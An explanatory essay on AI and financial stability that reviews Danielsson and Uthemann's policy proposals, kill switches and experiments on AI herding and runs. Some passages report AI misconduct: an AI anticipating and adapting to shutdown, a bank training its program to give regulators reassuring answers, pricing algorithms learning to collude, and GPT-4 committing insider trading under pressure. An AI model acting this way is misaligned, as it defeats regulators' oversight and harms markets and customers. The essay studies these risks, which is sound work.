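According to Danielsson's 2026 slides, liquidity is withdrawn within minutes to hours, while the official response takes days to weeks. Existing safeguards may also be designed for slower withdrawals. The liquidity coverage ratio, an international rule, requires banks to hold enough liquid assets to cover 30 days of withdrawals under stress. Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that its assumptions will hold once AI manages banks' cash.

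The argument is convincing for shares and bonds, which a program can sell at once, but weaker for funding. A bank that has lent money for three months usually can't demand it back tomorrow, however fast its software is. AI can shorten the time it takes to decide, but contracts and payment systems still limit how fast some of the money can leave.

### From a kill switch to an automatic response

In 2019 Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann wanted officials to have a kill switch for an AI that ran part of financial regulation, because nobody could know how it would behave in its first crisis.

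By 2024 Danielsson and Uthemann had come to doubt this remedy. In *How the Financial Authorities Can Respond to AI Threats to Financial Stability* (2024), they consider suspending private AI that takes too much risk, much as exchanges suspend trading, but object that nobody may know how the system will work without an important AI engine. In *Taking advantage of AI*, they similarly warn that switching off an authority's own AI could be "impossible or very unsafe" once officials depend on it. Danielsson adds that an AI might anticipate the shutdown and adapt to it.

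In the 2025 policy brief, Danielsson and Uthemann argue that the central bank's response should be automatic. They expect committees to be too slow, and they think requiring human approval could make a run more likely, because a private AI that predicts help will arrive too late has more reason to withdraw immediately.

They propose two kinds of automatic response. One follows a fixed rule. In the other, the central bank's AI tests possible interventions and carries out the best one, either by itself or under human supervision. The second would rely on AI in the situation where they trust it least. A fixed rule avoids this problem because officials can design it in calm times, so nobody has to trust a machine's judgement during the crisis.

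### Triggered facilities

The fixed rule would operate through a triggered facility, meaning central bank lending or asset purchases that start automatically when a preset market condition is met, such as certain indicators reaching a set level. A bank might receive cash or securities this way. Danielsson and Uthemann think large investors other than banks may need access too.

The main purpose is to change what investors expect. If they know the central bank will step in once prices have fallen by a certain amount, they have no reason to coordinate on a strategy that pays only if prices fall further. Danielsson and Uthemann compare this to a central bank announcing a short-term interest rate. The market moves to that rate because traders know the bank can enforce it, and the bank may not have to intervene.

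The payoffs in the basic game show how this could work, though Danielsson and Uthemann do not calculate it. With *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, suppose the facility halves the loss from staying in a crisis, from 1 to 0.5. The threshold then falls from 0.5 to one-third, so some systems that would have failed now survive. Danielsson and Uthemann write that a facility would "raise the cut-off", but they can't mean θ\*, since raising θ\* would make the system more fragile.

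A preset trigger is predictable, and the authors had earlier called predictability a weakness in a supervisor. The two positions are compatible up to a point. A firm gains from knowing exactly where a rule stops, but in a panic, knowing that help is coming removes the reason to run, provided the system is sound and only fear threatens it. A trigger based on prices can't distinguish such a panic from a fall that reflects real losses, so the central bank may end up supporting firms that should fail.

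Traders might also push prices down to the trigger and profit from the rebound. Trading halts on stock exchanges offer some evidence that preset thresholds change behaviour. Cecchetti and colleagues cite research showing that volatility rises sharply as a price approaches the level that triggers a halt, which makes the halt more likely. The comparison is imperfect because a halt closes the market, so traders may rush to sell before it, while a facility provides cash. A central bank could make manipulation harder by requiring several indicators to move or by using average prices, but it would then respond more slowly.

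Moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss, is a harder problem. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that a well-designed facility keeps moral hazard low because it prevents the run and banks rarely need to use it. But a bank can hold less cash because the facility exists, even if it never borrows.

The policy brief suggests collateral requirements and haircuts as safeguards. With a 10% haircut, a bank that pledges bonds worth $100 million can borrow only $90 million, so the central bank is protected if the bonds lose up to a tenth of their value. Haircuts do less to restrain the bank. To discourage risk-taking, the terms would have to make relying on the facility more expensive than holding enough cash in the first place. Danielsson and Uthemann do not propose a trigger level, an interest rate or a haircut size, so it is hard to judge whether their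 facility would discourage risk-taking.

In *The global financial system in 2026*, Danielsson thinks financial authorities who fight every crisis make the same mistake US authorities made with forest fires. For much of the twentieth century, US authorities fought every fire, which let undergrowth build up and made the fires they couldn't stop much larger. An automatic facility would lead to the same mistake unless it were set to trigger only under severe stress.

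### Links, shared training and a registry

AI-to-AI links would let a regulator's AI test how a firm's AI would react to an event or policy. The regulator might query each bank's program on what it would do if government bonds fell by 5%. It would add up the responses, work out how the resulting sales would move prices, and send the new prices back for another round. After several rounds, it might find the point at which many programs began to sell together. The Bank of England ran a similar two-round exercise with financial firms and published the results in 2024. Danielsson and Uthemann say that AI links would be faster and allow more rounds.

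This is the most original of their proposals, because it could supply some of the missing data on how firms behave under stress. A regulator could put the program that will make a bank's trades through a hundred imaginary crises, which it can't do with the bank's executives. The answers would be useful only if the program behaved the same way in a real crisis. A bank could also train the program to give reassuring answers. Cecchetti and colleagues note that modern AI can answer the same question differently each time.

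Federated learning addresses the legal barriers to sharing data. Each authority trains a copy of a model on its own confidential records and shares only the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The authorities then combine the weights into one model. Danielsson and Uthemann are too confident when they say there is practically no way to recover individual records from the weights. In 2019 Zhu, Liu and Han reconstructed training images and text from the updates that participants share during this kind of training, so authorities would need further protection.

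An AI registry would be simpler. Firms would report which AI systems they use for important tasks, who supplied them and what data trained them. If many banks used the same engine to manage their cash, the regulator would know that they might all run at the same time. The registry would miss chatbots that staff use without permission, a practice Danielsson considers impossible to prevent entirely, but those chatbots are unlikely to control a bank's funding.

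All of this requires expertise inside the authorities. Danielsson and Uthemann want financial stability departments, not IT departments, to lead the work. Pay is an obstacle to hiring. They cite a Bloomberg figure of $901,000 for the median salary of data and AI specialists at US banks in 2022, about as much as the highest-paid central bank governors earn. Authorities can save money by adapting a general model that a vendor has already trained, and Danielsson and Uthemann expect most authorities to rely on outside firms.

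That could make the authorities part of the monoculture they are supposed to monitor. If a regulator uses the same model as the banks, it may miss the same dangers and then treat everyone's agreement as evidence that the system is safe. Danielsson acknowledges this risk in his 2026 slides. A single federated model could create the same problem among regulators. Using local vendors, as he and Uthemann recommend, gives an authority more control over its data but does not ensure that the model will detect different risks. Their advice to consult several vendors would help only if the vendors' models had different designs and training data.

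### What central banks had done by late 2026

As of late 2026, no central bank appears to have adopted or formally rejected either a triggered facility for AI-driven runs or a network of AI-to-AI links. Danielsson and Uthemann acknowledge that some existing crisis facilities have triggers, but most depend on human decisions. The Bank of Korea has come closest to following their advice on in-house capability, since it runs its own platform on a domestic AI model.

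Official advice has been more cautious than Danielsson and Uthemann's. In their December 2025 report, Cecchetti and colleagues concluded that existing policy tools were probably sufficient if authorities recalibrated them, and recommended wider use of trading halts. Citing Danielsson and Uthemann, they also said that central banks may need to consider whether their lending can reach more kinds of institution much faster. The IMF's *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (2026) advised investment in supervisory capacity, which Danielsson and Uthemann also want. But it called for explainability and human oversight when supervisors use AI, whereas Danielsson thinks a demand for full explanations from AI cannot be met.

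In June 2026 Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that AI trading agents could amplify volatility if they reacted in unison and might require new regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). Days later, Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reported that the Bank was exploring kill switches, an idea that Danielsson and Uthemann abandoned. Their objection has less force here because stopping a trading agent is less drastic than disconnecting the program that manages a bank's cash. It would still matter if other traders had come to depend on that agent to buy when they wanted to sell.

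In October the Bank of England was considering a stress test of AI's effect on the financial sector, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). In November its Financial Policy Committee, which oversees the stability of the UK financial system, examined how many AI agents responding to similar information could affect markets. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported the committee's warning that such agents could amplify volatility and pressure on liquidity. The warning is close to Danielsson and Uthemann's diagnosis, but the Bank has not adopted their main remedy.

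## Experiments and market evidence on AI herding and runs

Danielsson and Uthemann assume that AI investors maximise profit and reason well about one another. Economists have since run similar games with real AI programs. The closest test is in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank (ECB) working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues.

### A fund that investors can leave early

In their game, 50 investors each hold one share in a mutual fund. Twenty of them never move. The other 30 decide at the same moment whether to redeem their share for a certain payment of 1 or to stay. The fund has to sell assets at a discount to pay those who leave, so each payment of 1 uses up 1.25 of assets. An investor who stays receives

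*(50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W) × 2θ*

where *W* is the number who redeem. Here θ measures how well the fund's investments perform, not the share of investors needed to cause a crisis. If θ is 0.6, staying pays 1.2 when nobody redeems, exactly 1 when 20 others do, and only 0.79 when all 29 others do.

An investor should redeem whatever the others do if θ is below 0.5, and should stay if θ is above about 0.77. Between those values, theory allows either a full run or no run.

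The researchers filled the 30 places with two kinds of AI. The first kind used Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which action earns the most in each situation. Each program kept one score for redeeming and another for staying, and moved the score a tenth of the way towards the latest payoff after every round. It played 500,000 rounds, experimenting often at first and rarely later. The other investors were copies of DeepSeek R1-0528, a language model, developed in China, that writes out its reasoning. Every copy received the same instructions and decided once, without practice.

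| Condition | Q-learning investors | Language-model investors |
|---|---|---|
| All see θ, no default risk | All redeem below 0.56 and all stay above it | Split between 0.5 and 0.77 |
| All see θ, fund may default | Redeem up to about 0.85 | Almost the same as without default risk |
| Each sees a noisy private estimate of θ | Redeem more than theory predicts | Switch near the theoretical threshold |

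The fund now paid 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise. This default risk left the average return unchanged, so it should have made no difference. At a θ of 0.8, staying earned more on average than redeeming, even if all 29 other investors redeemed. The Q-learning investors learned to stay at first, but later drifted back to redeeming.

Anand and colleagues explain this by the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned by a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. Suppose a program's score for staying is 1.6, and five defaults in a row lower it to 0.94, just below the certain 1 from redeeming. The program then redeems, and because it now rarely experiments, the low score is seldom corrected, even though staying would have paid more.

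Smaller losses reduced the bias. When a default returned 0.75 instead of nothing and the average return was again unchanged, the switch point fell by about 0.2, and the programs no longer redeemed where staying was clearly better. Slower learning only delayed the bias. Constant experimentation would have corrected it, but Anand and colleagues consider that unrealistic because training is expensive. A trading firm that noticed the bias might well think the expense worthwhile.

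### What the fund game says about Danielsson and Uthemann's claims

The Q-learning result supports the claim that programs of one design can all pull out at once without communicating. Anand and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Yang in which two Q-learning programs set off a currency attack. But the Q-learning investors ran because they had misjudged the fund, a mistake that better AI could avoid, whereas Danielsson and Uthemann's investors run because they correctly fear that others will.

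The language models' disagreement complicates the idea of risk monoculture, because 30 copies of the same model did not all act alike, even with the randomness in their answers set to the minimum. At a θ of 0.55, some copies stayed after predicting that the others would stay. Others redeemed after predicting a run, treating both outcomes as equally likely or basing their choice on the worst case.

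Disagreement did not make the fund safe, because at that value of θ, 14 redemptions by others are enough to make staying a mistake. The experiment also gave the models no rumour or similar signal that might have led them all to predict the same outcome. When the researchers removed every reference to funds and money, fewer copies chose the equivalent of redeeming. They suspect that financial language triggers caution that the model learned in training. If so, a vendor's standard instructions could push many clients' programs in the same direction.

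With private estimates, the language models behaved much as the theory predicts. Each copy now reasoned that the others would redeem below some cut-off, and redemptions changed around the theoretical threshold, which is about 0.57 with the experiment's numbers. The change was abrupt when estimates were accurate to within 0.01 and gradual when they could be wrong by 0.05, consistent with Danielsson and Uthemann's argument about sharper information. In one round with θ at 0.55, however, 16 of the 30 copies redeemed, whereas the formula gives an average of 21 or 22. Chance in the private estimates could account for some of that gap.

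The model may have recognised the problem from its training data, since some of its reasoning identified it as a global game. Anand and colleagues reply that a model reciting known solutions would not have given conflicting answers, as this one did, in the version without private estimates. But they tried disguised wordings only in that version, so recognition remains a possible explanation for the close fit. This matters little for Danielsson and Uthemann's argument, because an AI that has learned the theory and acts on it is the kind of investor they assume.

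The experiment does not test the effect that raises the crisis threshold in Danielsson and Uthemann's model. In the main game every investor who redeems gets paid, so AI cannot get out more reliably than people.

### Herding in a trading game

The Federal Reserve staff paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) tests whether AI traders copy one another. It repeats a 2009 experiment by Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino on 32 finance professionals in London.

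The asset in this game is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time, sees the earlier trades and the current price, and chooses to buy, sell or do nothing. Hansen and Lee gave these choices to four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro. They called a decision rational if the trader would buy on a good signal and sell on a bad one.

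In one version, the price adjusts fully to each trade, so copying others is never profitable. In the other, the market maker doubts that there is any news and so adjusts the price slowly, which can make copying profitable.

| Decision | Humans | AI average |
|---|---|---|
| Price adjusts fully: rational | 46% | 61% |
| Price adjusts fully: same trade whatever the signal | 19% | 9% |
| Price adjusts slowly: rational | 51% | 97% |
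| Price adjusts slowly: same trade whatever the signal | 12% | 0% |

Results varied widely between models. With full price adjustment, Llama was rational in 98% of decisions, but Claude 3.5 and Nova Pro were rational in only 37% and 38%, less often than the humans, mostly because they declined to trade on one of the two signals. When AI traders ignored their signal, they traded against the crowd.

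Calling the models' behaviour "rational" also overstates it. Most of them valued the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, ignoring what earlier trades revealed. In one round, four of six earlier traders had bought and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 should have valued the asset at 83 even after a bad signal, so buying was right whichever signal it received, but it chose to sell on a bad one. In the version with slow prices, following the crowd was the best choice in 37% of decisions, but the AI traders never did it.

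Hansen and Lee then told the models when herding would be profitable. The models herded in 47% of decisions in the slow-price version, and their average earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. The models needed to be told which situations called for copying, because a general instruction to act as a profit-maximising professional trader had made little difference. A real firm could not give such exact advice, though it could train a program on the profits from past trades.

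The effect on prices is closer to what Danielsson and Uthemann predict. In a revised version of the paper (2026), Hansen and Lee used the measured behaviour to simulate 1,000 markets, each over 100 rounds. When traders behaved like the uninstructed AI, prices moved towards the asset's true value faster than with human traders. Prices usually moved faster still when the AI traders had been told when to herd. In three-quarters of the markets with these instructed traders, the final error was no more than 0.13, but in the worst it was 99.99, about the maximum possible for an asset worth 0 or 100. In that market, a few early traders with wrong signals had started a herd that never corrected itself. "Lower volatility and fatter tails" describes this pattern well, although the simulation assumed that traders never changed their behaviour.

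Another test shows how copies of one model can fail together. When the researchers made red the good signal and green the bad one, Claude 3.5 got every decision wrong, while Claude 3.7 was unaffected. When everyone uses the same model, the danger may therefore be a shared weakness more than a shared strategy, and that weakness can disappear with the next model.

Less herding in this game does not mean fewer runs. In the game, other people's trades matter because they contain information about the asset, and a trader who ignores them can still do well. In a run, other people's withdrawals reduce what is left for those who stay, so an investor with good private information that a bank is sound may still have to withdraw. The game also has no borrowed money and no risk of bankruptcy, so it cannot show the abrupt change from seeking profit to seeking survival that Danielsson and Uthemann expect.

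In a discussion of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Haoyang Liu raises a different problem, which is that almost everything an AI knows about a real market is public, so it is unclear what would count as its private signal. Hansen and Lee partly accept this in their revision. If investors use AI to decide whether news is good or bad, they may all start from the same signal, and trading faithfully on it would lead them to trade in the same direction.

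### Collusion and insider trading

Danielsson and Uthemann also worry that AI programs will learn from each other to manipulate markets or form cartels. They cite an experiment by Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020), in which Q-learning programs set prices for competing firms. The programs learned to keep prices high without communicating. If one cut its price, the other cut too, and both then gradually raised their prices again.

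That took hundreds of thousands of rounds, too many to fit within a financial crisis. In newer work, Sara Fish and colleagues (2024) found that language models reached high prices quickly, and that small changes in their instructions affected how high those prices were. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji (2025) found that trading programs can also learn to collude. These results show that AI can coordinate, but Anand and colleagues distinguish a cartel, which is "win-win" for its members, from the run in their fund game, which was "lose-lose". A program good at finding profitable cooperation might therefore avoid some runs.

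In their insider-trading experiment (2023), Scheurer and colleagues put a single agent, GPT-4, under pressure through a manager's complaints about poor results and a failed search for safer trades. The model broke the rules less often when they removed some of that pressure. In *Chat Bankman-Fried* (2024), Claudia Biancotti and colleagues at the Bank of Italy asked several language models to act as the head of a financial firm who could misuse customers' money to cover the firm's debts. The models differed widely in how often they did so, and stricter regulation in the scenario made misuse less likely. Both experiments show that a regulator can't assume a program will follow the law just because its instructions mention it, though neither experiment involves a run.

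### Automated selling in 1987, 2007 and 2010

Real markets offer older evidence on what happens when many traders follow similar rules. The best-known case is portfolio insurance, which institutions used in the 1980s to limit losses on shares. The strategy was to sell more and more index futures, contracts whose value follows the share market, as prices fell. Bookstaber (2017), in *This Is the End*, describes running such programs at Morgan Stanley for clients including Chrysler, Ford and Gillette. Each client could reasonably expect to find buyers, but all the clients would need them at the same time.

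On 19 October 1987 the S&P 500 fell 20.5% and index futures fell nearly 29%, according to MoneyWeek's *We face a bigger threat than 1987*. Automated selling probably made an existing weakness worse, and Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to have the same effect. Most accounts blame portfolio insurance, an automated selling strategy, and the larger fall in futures fits that explanation. However, the strategy was used mainly in the United States, and *The Illusion of the Perpetual Money Machine* (2012) describes falls from East Asia to South America. It emphasises the five years of accelerating share prices before the crash.

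The crash also inspired an early computer model of a market with different kinds of trader, which Kim and Markowitz published in 1989. According to *Agent-based Models of Financial Markets*, there was little theory at the time on whether portfolio insurance made prices more volatile. In Kim and Markowitz's simulations it did, and the market became less stable as more investors used it. The other investors in the model bought when prices fell, so the mix of strategies mattered more than whether trading was automatic.

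In August 2007, several hedge funds that chose shares by statistical rules lost heavily over three days, even though the wider US market rose on the first two. Danielsson and Uthemann cite Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo, who concluded that at least one large fund had probably sold its holdings in a hurry, which lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned and raised the prices of those they had bet against. Much of the loss reversed on the fourth day, too late for funds that had borrowed and been forced to sell. This is good evidence for monoculture, since the funds had built their models separately and still ended up with similar positions.

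The flash crash of 6 May 2010 was much faster, taking only minutes. US regulators traced it to a program selling $4.1 billion of index futures at a pace that depended on trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders passed the contracts rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume and prompted the program to sell faster. An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then halted trading for five seconds, which helped to steady prices, and most of the fall reversed within about half an hour.

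None of the three episodes caused a systemic crisis by itself, as Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann acknowledge for 1987. The episodes therefore support the claims about speed and similar strategies much better than the claim that AI will make crises more severe.

Customers using phones and computers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day in March 2023, and regulators closed it the next day. They were fast enough to bring the bank down without AI, but Rodríguez Fernández (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability*, uses the case to imagine an even faster run driven by AI.

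### AI in finance today

Rodríguez Fernández cites a 2026 ECB figure that roughly 90% of the larger euro-area banks use AI. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 75% of UK financial firms used AI, and the three largest suppliers provided 44% of the AI models that firms bought from outside, up from 18% in 2022.

These numbers are weak evidence about the risk of a run because they count a bank that uses AI to summarise documents the same as one that lets it manage cash. In the Bank of England's survey, only 2% of the uses that firms reported involved fully autonomous decisions, though that share may have risen since 2024. The 44% excludes models that firms built themselves. Assessing the risk would require asking firms which programs can move money without approval, how much money they control and what they are told to do when prices fall.

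Figures for trading are higher but harder to interpret. Anand and colleagues say that algorithmic trading based on machine learning accounts for 60–70% of share trading in the United States and other large markets. The IMF gives about 70% for all algorithmic trading of US shares, including programs that follow fixed rules. Anand and colleagues' figure may therefore include many programs that don't learn.

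The IMF found that exchange-traded funds run with AI traded more than other funds, and that their trading jumped in the market turmoil of March 2020. This is consistent with Danielsson and Uthemann's concern about procyclicality, but heavy trading doesn't show that the funds sold as prices fell, and they did not cause the turmoil. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) used ChatGPT outages as a natural experiment and found that they affected trading, so investors were already relying on the chatbot enough to influence the market. However, the outages can't show whether its advice leads investors to sell together in a panic.

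In June 2026 Hansen and Lee still described the market-wide effects of generative AI as "yet to realize". If a crash does involve AI agents, it will be hard to tell whether they copied one another or reacted separately to the same bad news. Hansen and Lee note that studies of human herding have long had the same difficulty. Trading records show who sold and when, but regulators would also need the agents' instructions and reasoning to find out why.
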